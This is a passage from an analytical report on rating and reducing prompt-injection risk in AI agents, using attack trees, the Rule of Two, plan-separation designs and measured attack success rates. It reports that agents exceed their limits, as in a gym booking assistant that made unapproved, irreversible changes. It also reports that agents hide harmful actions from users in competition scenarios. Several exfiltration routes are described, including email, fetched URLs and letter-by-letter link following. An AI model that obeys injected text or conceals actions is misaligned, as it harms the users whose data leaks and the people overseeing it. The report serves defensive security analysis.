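The controls lower each route's residual success to Low. If the routes require Moderate skill, this attacker's capability fit is Moderate, the combined likelihood is Low and the risk is 3. If they require only Low skill, the fit is High, the combined likelihood rises only to Moderate and the risk is 6. A rating of 6 fits the written account better, since the attack it describes requires no technical skill beyond writing a convincing message with embedded instructions.

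Two other routes cast doubt on the risk rating of 3. The browser tool also runs outside the container, and a manipulated agent could open a page on the attacker's server with customer records in the URL. Neither of the added controls clearly covers that. The restriction on email recipients has a more basic problem because the attacker is a customer. A list that permits replies to customers lets the agent send the records straight to the attacker, while a list that blocks them prevents the agent from doing its support work. If either route is open, the exfiltration objective stays High and the risk stays at 9.

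The same difficulty with the tables affects a scenario in which a competitor disrupts the booking platform by planting instructions in a web page that the developer asks the agent to research. The agent then runs a query that pairs every booking with every other booking, which exhausts the database. In the published rating, time limits and cost checks on queries reduce the risk from 9 to 3. However, the competitor has Moderate capability, so the fit is High unless the vector requires High skill, which a one-line query hardly does. With a High fit, the tables give a Moderate likelihood and a risk of 6.

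The difference between 3 and 6 could determine whether a release goes ahead, because many organisations would accept a Moderate risk and escalate a High one. The recalculation doesn't change the main lesson of the case, that closing one exit does little while others remain open. But a reviewer who uses MATRA should record the fit, the residual success and the combined likelihood for every vector, so that someone else can repeat the calculation.

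### A harmful update with no attacker

In another OpenClaw scenario, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition that the bookings must be unpaid, so it cancels every old booking, including paid ones. Customers receive false cancellation notices, the payment system tries to refund completed transactions, and the revenue reports are wrong.

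Capability fit does not apply when there is no attacker, so Van hamme and colleagues replace it with inherent likelihood, here the chance that the model makes the mistake at all. They rate it Moderate. The agent has unrestricted permission to change the database, so the likelihood that a mistaken command takes effect is High. The lower of these two ratings is Moderate, which combines with the High impact to give a risk of 6. If the developer gives the agent a read-only database account, the command cannot take effect and the risk falls to 3.

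These scores use a different rule from the one for attackers, which would overrate accidents. No control reduces the chance of a mistake, so its residual success is High, and the attackers' combination table would turn Moderate and High into High, giving the scenario a score of 9. The analysis instead caps the result at the inherent likelihood, which makes sense because a mistake cannot cause harm more often than the model makes it.

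The impact rating is less settled. The system's owner rated accidental corruption of the database as Moderate and deliberate corruption as High. MATRA gives a scenario the highest rating across its threat sources, so the accident is also rated High. If it were rated Moderate, the risk would be 4 before the control and 2 after it. High seems right for this accident, since a customer whose paid booking disappears suffers the same loss whoever caused it.

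The read-only account also prevents the agent from doing what the developer asked, which the score does not reflect. The analysis offers an alternative in which the agent prepares the change and a person confirms it before the database makes it permanent. This lets the agent do the task, but it relies on the person noticing a missing condition.

A review that lists only adversaries would miss this scenario, and the usual controls wouldn't help. An injection filter looks for hostile text, and this scenario has none. Isolating the agent's commands from the network doesn't help either, because the agent needs the database to do its work. Risk assessments have long covered accidents, and NIST lists authorised users who mishandle sensitive information and administrators who set the wrong privileges alongside fires and floods. When an agent acts without confirmation, there is one less step at which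 someone could catch such a mistake before it causes harm.

Even the OpenClaw assessment may list too few accidents. It considers accidental damage to the database's integrity but treats accidental disclosure of its contents as not applicable. But the agent reads customer records and answers customer emails, so it could put one customer's booking details into a reply to another.

### Rating the example assistant

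Suppose the company applies MATRA to the theft of customer contracts through the example assistant. The threat source is a stranger with Low capability who publishes a web page containing instructions. The sales director rates the impact High because the company cannot recall a leaked contract, although Moderate would be defensible if the theft affected only one small customer.

The provider's training against injection is the only control on the manipulation objective. The reviewer can record it in either of two places:

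- If the training means that a successful injection requires Moderate skill, the fit is Moderate. With residual success left at High, the likelihood is High.
- If anyone can copy a working injection, the required skill is Low and the fit is High. With residual success lowered to Moderate to reflect the training, the likelihood is again High.

A reviewer who records the training in both places gets a rating of Moderate, and the scenario's risk falls from 9 to 6 even though the assistant has not changed. As with AIVSS, each control should count only once.

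The assistant can leak the contracts by email or in the address of a page it fetches. Both routes are easy once the assistant is following the stranger's instructions, and no control covers them. If the company requires approval for emails to outside addresses, page fetching stays open and the risk remains 9. If it also limits fetching to addresses that the assistant's own search has returned, both routes have Low residual success. Their fit is still High, so the likelihood is Moderate and the risk falls to 6.

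Under the tables, no control can bring an easy route below Moderate. That limit makes little sense for a route that no longer exists, and neither does the floor on AIVSS's mitigation factor. MATRA includes only the vectors that a system's architecture allows, so a reviewer who removes the email tool should delete that vector from the tree instead of rating it Low. The reviewer should record the deletion and the reason for it, so that the vector goes back into the tree if somebody reconnects the tool.

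The review of the assistant also needs a scenario without an attacker. An account manager might ask the assistant to send new prices to one customer, and it might include another customer's prices by mistake. The company can estimate how often this will happen because it controls the volume of email. If 200 account managers each send 250 emails a year through the assistant, and one email in 10,000 contains this mistake, the company should expect five a year. NIST rates accidents that happen between one and ten times a year as Moderate. The company could get the actual number of emails from the tool platform's log and check a sample of them to replace the guessed error rate.

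### Judgement, attempts and interacting paths

Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that MATRA's likelihoods rely on expert judgement. They defend the three-level scales as deliberately coarse and point out that a reader can audit the rating at every node. They also suggest calibrating the ratings with red-team results or operating logs. Coarse scales make false precision less likely, but they also increase the effect of each judgement. When the impact is High, moving the scenario's likelihood by one level changes the risk by 3 points, as the disagreement over required skill showed.

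NIST warns that different experts can reach significantly different results unless an organisation defines each level clearly or illustrates it with examples. For an agent, a team could define "High" residual success to mean that the vector worked in most of its own tests, and "Low" to mean that it failed against testers who revised their attacks. NIST also recommends writing the reasons beside each value.

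MATRA's likelihood rating also leaves out how often anyone will try an attack, which managers may assume it includes. Assessors treat that as a yes-or-no question when they choose threat sources, and the later ratings cover only whether an attempt would succeed. A High rating for the malicious customer means that a customer who tried would probably get the records, not that someone will probably try this year.

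NIST's tables give the same case a lower rating. Suppose the developer thinks an attempt is unlikely in the next year but would be highly likely to cause harm. NIST combines Low and High into a Moderate overall likelihood, which with High impact gives a Moderate risk, while MATRA's rating is Very High. Even when likelihood and impact are both High, the risk is High under NIST and Very High under MATRA, so an organisation should not compare the two methods' ratings by their labels.

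MATRA takes the more cautious approach and leaves out how often attacks will be attempted. There is a good argument for this, because nobody has a reliable count of how many customers will try to manipulate a support agent. But the omission makes it harder to decide whether to spend money on preventing a rare attack or an accident that happens every month. A reviewer can fix this by adding an estimate of attempts over a stated period next to the MATRA rating.

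MATRA's rule for combining vectors takes only the highest likelihood within an objective, so it ignores the number of routes. If an attacker had five independent routes, each with a 30% chance of success, at least one would succeed with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, but MATRA would rate the objective as if there were one route. Real routes are seldom independent, since an injection that fails in an email may fail on a web page for the same reason. The true figure would therefore usually lie between 30% and 83%.

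Taking the lowest likelihood across objectives errs in the other direction, by overstating the chance that all of them succeed. If two objectives were independent and each had an even chance, both would succeed only a quarter of the time, but the rule would still rate the pair as having an even chance. The error is probably small for agents, because a model that has started following an attacker's instructions is likely to carry out the later steps too.

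Van hamme and colleagues admit that the rule may understate the risk when several moderate paths interact. In OpenClaw, for example, an injected instruction might first alter the long-term memory, a scenario with only Moderate impact, and the altered memory might later steer the agent while it handles customer records. Rating the two events in separate trees would leave out the connection between them. Such chains are a practical concern, as *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) identified attacks that cross several layers of the system in its study of 470 security advisories. MATRA partly addresses this by examining the full attack surface, meaning every feasible vector, alongside the easiest path. This would also show that blocking curl had some effect, even though the score stayed at 9.

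Trees can also be incomplete, because an analyst includes only the techniques that the catalogues list or that come to mind. A missing branch has no rating to challenge. When researchers publish a new technique, the tree helps the team find which objectives and scenarios it affects, but only if someone on the team has heard of the technique.

### Starting from what the agent can do

NIST warns that the choice of starting point (threats, impacts or vulnerabilities) can bias an assessment's results, and recommends a second pass from a different one. A list of what an agent can do is a convenient starting point for that second pass. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) proposes such a list in its Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, developed at Singapore's government technology agency and the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The paper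 argues that a detailed, customised assessment of every agent is unsustainable, and that threat modelling is too complex for developers without security training.

Under their framework, a central team maintains a register of risks, and developers look up the entries that apply to their agent. Each risk has a source, a way of failing and a resulting hazard. The source can be a component of the agent, such as its model or memory, or part of the system's design, such as its access controls. It can also be a capability, meaning an action the agent can take on its own, such as searching the internet, running code or sending official messages. The three ways of failing are agent failure, outside manipulation and malfunction of a tool or resource. The register therefore already includes accidents, so reviewers don't have to remember to add them.

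The developer scores each applicable risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. Risks that meet the organisation's minimum scores for both require controls. Khoo and colleagues apply this method to a hypothetical research agent that searches the web and writes reports. Of its 38 applicable risks, 10 met the minimums of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and the register listed 17 controls for them. Prompt injection through malicious websites scored 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, because attackers need no access to the system and several real cases exist.

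A hypothetical coding agent had 48 applicable risks, of which 25 were relevant under a lower likelihood minimum of 3. One was that the agent could delete database tables or files, either through its own failure or because an attacker manipulated it. The agent worked only in a test environment, so the impact was 3. The likelihood was 4 because a coding tool from Replit had already caused such a loss.

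Requiring minimum scores for both impact and likelihood shortens the list, but it can remove the wrong risks. With the research agent's settings, a catastrophic risk scoring 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood would require no controls, while a risk scoring 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood would. An organisation that uses the framework should list every risk with the highest impact score, whatever its likelihood.

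The register also separates steps that are dangerous mainly in combination. For the example assistant, injection belongs under internet access, reading contracts under file and data management, and sending them out under official communication, but stealing a contract requires all three. Khoo and colleagues name such combinations as a common form of residual risk, but someone still has to work out what each one makes possible, and an attack tree is a good way to do that. A company with many agents could use the register for all of them and reserve trees for those that take in outside text, read confidential material and can send data out.

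## Assuming prompt injection succeeds and limiting what the agent can reach

Reviewers who use an attack tree still have to judge how likely each step is, and prompt injection is the step they are least able to judge. Some security specialists therefore leave its likelihood out of the rating. They assume that an injection will eventually succeed and assess what the attacker would gain.

### The case for leaving likelihood out

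Attackers respond to a company's precautions and disks don't, so a company can't estimate successful attacks from past ones the way it estimates disk failures. Someone whose injection fails can reword it and try again with almost no effort. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A reviewer can't calculate the actual risk this way because nobody knows how many attempts to expect. Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", makes a similar point about commercial filters in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). Vendors advertise that their filters catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web application security.

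An estimate of likelihood also goes out of date whenever the provider changes the model or somebody publishes a new technique. Reach depends mostly on permissions and network rules, which the company sets and can check. Limits on reach also work against attacks nobody has invented yet. For example, if an agent has no way to send data out, an injection can't give it one, however the injection is worded.

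David C reaches a similar position by calling the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C doubts they can do the same for a language model. The impact of an injection is then the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. For the example assistant, that means imagining a stranger using the account manager's document search and mailbox.

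David C recommends safeguards that don't depend on a model, and likes a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. Under this rule, the example assistant would have no access to the shared drive while processing a stranger's web page, because the stranger has no access. David C puts these design limits first but still gives likelihood some weight, since the recommendations also include making injection harder and watching for failed attempts.

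### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can easily trick it into sending private data out, so Willison advises users to avoid the combination entirely.

The third property is the easiest to miss, because any tool that makes a web request can send data out, even if the request only loads an image. Sometimes one tool has all three properties. A connector for the code-hosting site GitHub could read public issues that anyone could file, read private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed the private contents. Willison lists more than a dozen affected products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, the target of the EchoLeak attack. The vendors usually fixed the problem by blocking the route that let data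 out, which is some evidence that limiting reach is the more practical fix.

The trifecta covers only theft, and an agent that cannot send anything out could still delete a database. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to harmful actions, using three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

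The rule allows an agent at most two of these in one session, meaning a run that starts with a fresh context. An agent that needs all three must not run autonomously and requires human approval or another reliable form of validation. Meta presents the rule as a temporary measure until research makes it possible to detect and refuse injections reliably.

Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. A travel assistant reads the web and the customer's details (AB), so it asks for confirmation before booking and cannot visit URLs it constructed. A research assistant browses freely and fills in forms (AC), so it uses a browser without saved logins. An internal coding agent changes production systems (BC), so it reads only material whose authorship the company has checked.

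An agent can also change pairs during a session. Meta's example starts on the web as AC, then permanently gives up external communication when it begins using internal systems. Such a switch needs careful timing. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, studied agents that follow a plan fixed before they read any outside text. The paper proves that if, by the first read of outside text, the platform has permanently withdrawn every tool an injection could call, then an injection that makes a single tool call cannot leak anything the agent would not also disclose if it ignored injected instructions.

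Withdrawing the sending tool later gives no such guarantee. In one of Dongol's test cases, the agent reads a stranger's email, loses its sending tool and then reads a secret. The secret is safe, but before losing the tool, the agent can send out private data already in its memory. Meta's example follows the same order, so it is safe only if the session starts without private data. An account manager's opening request could easily break that condition by quoting a contract.

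### Three configurations of the example assistant

| Configuration | A: outside text | B: private data | C: outward action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting:** all four tools, no approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fails |
| **Internal only:** document search and email, no web tools | Yes, in suppliers' files on the shared drive | Yes | Yes | Fails |
| **Guarded exits:** all four tools, with the restrictions described below | Yes | Yes | Restricted | Passes as AB |

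The internal-only configuration fails because its document search returns suppliers' files, which are outside text. A team that counted only web content as outside text would mistake the configuration for a BC agent and pass it. It would qualify if the search returned only files written by employees, which is how Meta's coding agent qualifies.

In the guarded-exits configuration, the account manager approves every email to an outside address, emails to colleagues are plain text, and the assistant can fetch only URLs that its own search has returned. Restricting email alone would not be enough, just as blocking one of several exits left Van hamme and colleagues' rating of OpenClaw at 9.

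The plain-text restriction exists because of a flaw in Microsoft Copilot Cowork that Willison (2026) describes. The agent could email its user without approval, and an attacker could use images in the email to leak data when the user opened it.

The limit on page fetching follows a rule from Anthropic's own fetch tool, which accepted addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned. Anthropic also let the tool follow links on pages it had fetched. According to Willison, Ayush Paul exploited this with a website that had a separate link for each letter. The page told Claude to find the user's profile by following the links letter by letter, and the sequence of requests revealed the user's name, city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links. The example assistant's limit also excludes these links, but an attacker with several pages in the search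 results could still learn a little from which page the assistant opened. The search provider would also see every query.

The approval has to cover the exact message. Dongol models an agent whose user approves use of the email tool, but not a particular email. An injected call can use up that approval to send private data before the agent sends the intended reply. The tool platform should therefore show the account manager the recipient and the complete text, and send only the message they approved.

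### Guidance from six agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and five partner agencies also emphasise what an agent can reach. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) states that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. The guidance sorts risks into five categories and gives a scenario for each. The last column applies the categories to the example assistant.

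| Category | ASD's scenario | Example assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker compromises a minor tool and inherits a procurement agent's access to payments and contracts | The document search opens every file the account manager can open |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on old permission decisions, so a compromised component can use its account functions | Page fetch accepts any address |
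| Behaviour | An agent installing security patches also deletes firewall logs because an insider's prompt asks for it | The assistant could send one customer's prices to another |
| Structural | Closely linked agents pass on errors and select a malicious outside tool | Limited, because there is only one agent |
| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment and nobody can tell which caused it | Emails go out in the account manager's name |

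The Rule of Two mainly covers the first two categories, so an agent can pass it without being checked against much of ASD's list. None of the three configurations meets ASD's stricter limit, which restricts agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. ASD's guidance also advises against giving any agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

Until security practices and standards mature, ASD advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency. This means isolating agents, keeping a way to return to a known good state, and requiring human approval for actions that are high-impact or hard to undo. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Reversibility is a useful addition to the Rule of Two, whose third property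 treats all changes of state alike, even though a company can restore an overwritten wiki page but can't make a leaked contract secret again.

In August, ASD (2026) described an incident that involved no attacker. ABC News had reported that an AI assistant made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted timeframe. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. ASD called this specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves its goal in a way that conflicts with the user's intention.

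The Rule of Two isn't designed to catch such cases, and Meta says explicitly that it doesn't cover agents' mistakes. The incident also suggests that a company can't always tell from an agent's permissions what it can reach. Presumably nobody meant to give the assistant control over other customers' places. ASD notes that agents can exploit vulnerabilities and weak controls in the services they use, so a reviewer should ask what those services would fail to stop an agent from doing.

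### Separating the plan from outside text

The Rule of Two removes a property for a whole session. Some newer designs keep all three properties but stop outside text from choosing the agent's actions. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Girrens and Wang (2026) describe its main parts in *SPA*. Suppose the account manager asks the agent to email the end date of a customer's contract to a named contact at that customer.

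1. A privileged model, which sees the request but no documents, writes a short program that finds the contract, extracts the date and sends it to the contact.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. To extract the date, it calls a quarantined model, which reads the contract but cannot call tools or change the program.
3. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it. The software checks these records against the tool's policy before every call.

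An instruction hidden in the contract could make the quarantined model return a wrong date but couldn't add a second email, because the model that wrote the program never reads the contract.

A fixed plan alone is not enough. In Girrens and Wang's example, an agent correctly follows a request to pay an invoice, but the invoice contains an attacker's account number. The records attached to each value are meant to catch this, for example by letting the system refuse payment details from an untrusted source.

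Labels can also control who receives data. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out the rule for a value z derived from x and y:

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The agent may send data without approval only if every recipient is allowed to read it. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read a contract, and Ben, Carl and Dina may read a price list, the agent needs approval to send a summary of both to anyone except Ben and Carl. Likewise, anything derived from untrusted text is untrusted.

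All of this depends on data being labelled correctly at the start. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that FIDES, a related Microsoft design, treats unlabelled data as trusted. On the example company's shared drive, a supplier's file could be treated as trusted whenever an employee saves it without a label.

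#### The cost in completed tasks

Most measurements of these designs' drawbacks use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks such as paying bills and handling messages. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, against 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Girrens and Wang's design, SPA, also plans first. Its label checks reduced attack success to zero but cut the share of completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because they rejected plans that used untrusted tool output in sensitive actions, which many legitimate tasks need to do.

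AgentDojo probably understates how much usefulness agents lose under designs that rely on an initial plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after seeing a result. CaMeL and other designs of this kind lost much of their usefulness on AgentDyn's 60 tasks, which all require such changes.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder still, because the planner cannot see what is on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes branches in advance for the screens the agent might meet. This kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, and stronger planning models did better. An attacker could still steer the agent onto the wrong branch, for example with an advertisement disguised as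 a cookie notice. The attacker was limited to the actions in the plan, but these could include clicking through to a malicious website.

There is less evidence on how well these designs withstand attackers who adapt to them. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against privilege rules, using one small open model and one attack template. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to bypass it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a model to revise attacks automatically. Of five defences that had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on another small model, only Progent did so against the revised attacks. Both results favour external limits on actions, but neither study tested CaMeL's full separation.

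### Useful agents that need all three properties

The obvious objection to the Rule of Two is that it excludes much of what people want agents to do. An inbox assistant, for example, reads strangers' messages, has access to private ones and sends replies. Meta concedes that the rule doesn't suit some sought-after uses, such as background processes where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

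Outside instructions are also often helpful. Li and colleagues give the example of a checkout page that tells the customer to log in first. But Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user named no action and left the agent to do whatever the content asked, which is a convenient way to delegate a task.

Defenders of the rule reply that an agent rarely needs all of property C. Willison thinks external communication is by far the easiest part of the trifecta to restrict without making an agent much less useful. He cites ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI released in June 2026. It limits outbound network requests, so an injection may still distort an answer but has fewer ways to send data out. OpenAI's head of security recommends it for people at elevated risk and acknowledges that it removes some functionality.

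A company can also split the work between two sessions. The account manager could research a customer in a session without document search, then draft the email in another session without web tools. The separation fails if the manager pastes text from the web into the second session, which people will sometimes do.

The objection shows that the rule is burdensome, but it doesn't reduce what the agent can reach. An inbox assistant that needs all three properties is as dangerous when compromised as one that has them by accident. Meta would still permit it under supervision, so its safety depends heavily on how good that supervision is.

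### Human approval wears out

The best evidence on supervision comes from coding agents, and it is discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic also commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one prompt replaced by a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

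The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The early figure still matters for the example assistant, because an account manager who sends 250 emails a year through it would see at most about one approval request per working day. That should limit fatigue, but if reviewers miss most dangerous requests even before they tire, reducing the number of requests will not be enough.

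What people are asked to approve also seems to matter. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they were shown, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may often reject a plan because they want different work rather than because they spotted a danger, but the rejections do suggest that people read plans.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that agents with label checks need fewer approvals, because a person has to decide only when a call breaks the policy. On AgentDojo, their designs cut the number of approvals by a factor of 1.5 to 2.9 compared with an agent that asked before every consequential action. The designs also let the user endorse a source once. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email instead of approving ten actions. That makes the one decision more important, because a hostile email would count as trusted once the user endorsed it.

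Another reply is to replace the person with an automated check, which Meta's wording allows if the check is reliable. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same study. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models using the check, although the attacks had been optimised against an earlier model. Willison accepts that the check is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation. As a counterexample, he describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package as an ordinary setup step. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

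For the example assistant, the evidence favours a fixed restriction over either kind of review. The tool platform could block outside email altogether or allow it only to contacts already recorded for the customer the manager has selected, and neither restriction depends on anyone noticing a hostile message.

### Ranking what the rule cannot rank

Under a pass-or-fail rule, systems with very different risks can get the same result. The starting configuration fails for both an account manager and a warehouse clerk, and the guarded configuration passes whether the company reviews outside emails or blocks them. Reviewers can capture much of this difference in risk by rating the impact of a successful injection, as David C's test suggests.

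| Configuration | Rule of Two | Worst result of a successful injection | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting, account manager | Fails | Any contract the manager can open goes to a stranger | High |
| Starting, warehouse clerk | Fails | Delivery schedules and other files the clerk can open go to a stranger | Low or Moderate |
| Guarded exits, outside email needs approval | Passes | A contract goes to a stranger if the manager approves the email | High |
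| Guarded exits, outside email blocked | Passes | The manager receives a false answer, or a few characters leak through page choices | Usually Low |

The clerk's configuration fails the rule but has a lower impact than the manager's, which passes with approval, so a company that relied on the rule alone could focus on the wrong configuration. Unlike the rule, the ratings also show the benefit of blocking outside email.

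The two High ratings are harder to separate. Approval makes the worst result less likely but no less severe, so a reviewer who refuses to estimate likelihood has to give it no credit. The same applies to the provider's training against injection and to any filter. Rating risk by what the agent can reach works well for controls that remove a capability, but a company that wants credit for controls that only reduce likelihood needs evidence of how often they fail.

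## What measured attack rates say about likelihood

Testers can supply that evidence by attacking the agent and counting how often they succeed. Other people can repeat a count but not a reviewer's estimate, and a count also reflects controls that only lower the odds of a successful attack. Anthropic published such counts for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 in the model's system card, the safety report released with it. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, attacks through a graphical interface had a 78.6% success rate by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with Anthropic's safeguards switched on.

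However, a reviewer needs to know how likely a scenario is in one deployment over a given period, whereas a test measures how often particular attackers beat a particular setup. Estimating that likelihood from the test result requires several assumptions, some of them poor.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

A low attack success rate may only mean that the testers used weak attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) retested 12 published defences, some meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the one trying to get past the model's rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Such papers usually rely on a fixed set of known attacks, or on automated attacks not tailored to the defence.

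The retest used adaptive attacks, in which an attacker repeatedly proposed attacks, ran them, scored the results and revised the best ones. In some tests the attacker was a program that learned from its scores, or one that used a language model to rewrite promising attempts. The team also ran an online contest with more than 500 human participants. The success rate exceeded 90% against most of the defences. The table shows the automated results for defences against injection in agents.

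| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify text as safe or hostile | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or hostile | 71% |
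| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the method |

With AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the rates for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had been as low as 1%. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%.

These adaptive rates are not likelihoods either. A figure of 95% is closer to the share of targets broken by the end of a long search than to the chance that one hostile page works. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to test whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. Against the classifiers, the attacking program also received the classifier's confidence score after each try, which a stranger writing web pages for the example assistant would not see. The 95% is a good reason to distrust the earlier 1%, but a reviewer can't simply replace the 1% with it.

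A failed automated attack doesn't show that a defence is secure. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. Nasr and colleagues note that testing can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust. They still see some use for classifiers, which stop unsophisticated attackers, so how much credit a filter deserves depends on the attacker in the scenario. Every defence in the table tries to make a model resist attacks or a detector notice them. None of them removes a capability, so the results aren't evidence against hard limits on what an agent can do.

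### A competition against 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives attack rates for individual models. The rates come from a three-week public competition. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by organising attacks on them, ran it with support from the UK's AI Security Institute and several model developers. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts in 41 scenarios, which covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen.

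Each scenario began partway through a task, just before the agent read outside content. The participant saw the conversation so far, knew which action to cause, and wrote the hostile part of that content. In one scenario, the action was marking an email about a critical deadline as read. The agent then took a single turn, which could include several tool calls. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the answer.

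Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5% of about 19,600. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were 1.0% and 1.3%. In the final results, participants broke all 37 scenarios at least once with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13 with Claude Opus 4.5. A model's family and training seemed to matter more than its general ability, since the correlation between ability and attack success rate was weak and not statistically significant.

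The concealment rule makes these rates too low for many reviews, because losing a contract harms a company whether or not the assistant mentions it afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and passed the concealment check in about 53% of those cases, which gives the published 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 passed the check in only 23.7% of its cases, so its rate of harmful actions must have been about 0.5 ÷ 0.237, or 2.1%. This calculation is rough because nine of the 41 scenarios used only one of the two checks. For the example assistant, the relevant figure for Claude Opus 4.5 would be about 2%, four times the published rate.

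Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on what an attack can achieve in a single turn, because real attackers would know less about the conversation. That is a fair reason to expect lower rates in practice, but the averages include beginners, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so a specialist would probably beat the average. It is safer to follow their other advice, which is not to read the absolute rates as measures of a model's security in a real deployment.

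### What the percentage is a percentage of

The competition's overall success rate depends on which attempts are counted. Participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judgement. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts, but 12.8% of the 67,634 that were submitted.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier contest in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The paper's headline average is 12.7% because it divides successes by user sessions instead. For indirect injection alone it gives 27.1%, against 5.7% for attacks typed directly by the user. The 27.1% isn't comparable with the 0.5% to 8.5% of the 2026 competition, because the two papers counted different things against different models. Models probably improved somewhat in the few months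 between the contests, but the difference between these figures doesn't show how much.

### Repeated attempts

Over k independent attempts, each with the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5, competition) | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 2.1% (the same model, counting unconcealed attacks) | 19% | 88% | Nearly 100% |
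| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, competition) | 59% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The table shows that 0.5% is not negligible, but it is a poor forecast because attempts on a language model are not independent. Its figures can be too high or too low.

The formula overestimates the chance of a successful attack when some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose 5% of attempts succeed in one scenario out of ten and none succeed in the other nine. The average rate is 0.5%, but someone who makes 100 attempts at a randomly chosen scenario has only about a 10% chance of success, not the 39% the formula predicts. Something like this happened in the competition. If the 0.5% rate had applied equally to all 37 scenarios, and participants had spread their 12,000 attempts evenly, each scenario would have faced about 324 attempts and about 30 scenarios would have been breached, but only 13 were.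 Uneven effort explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

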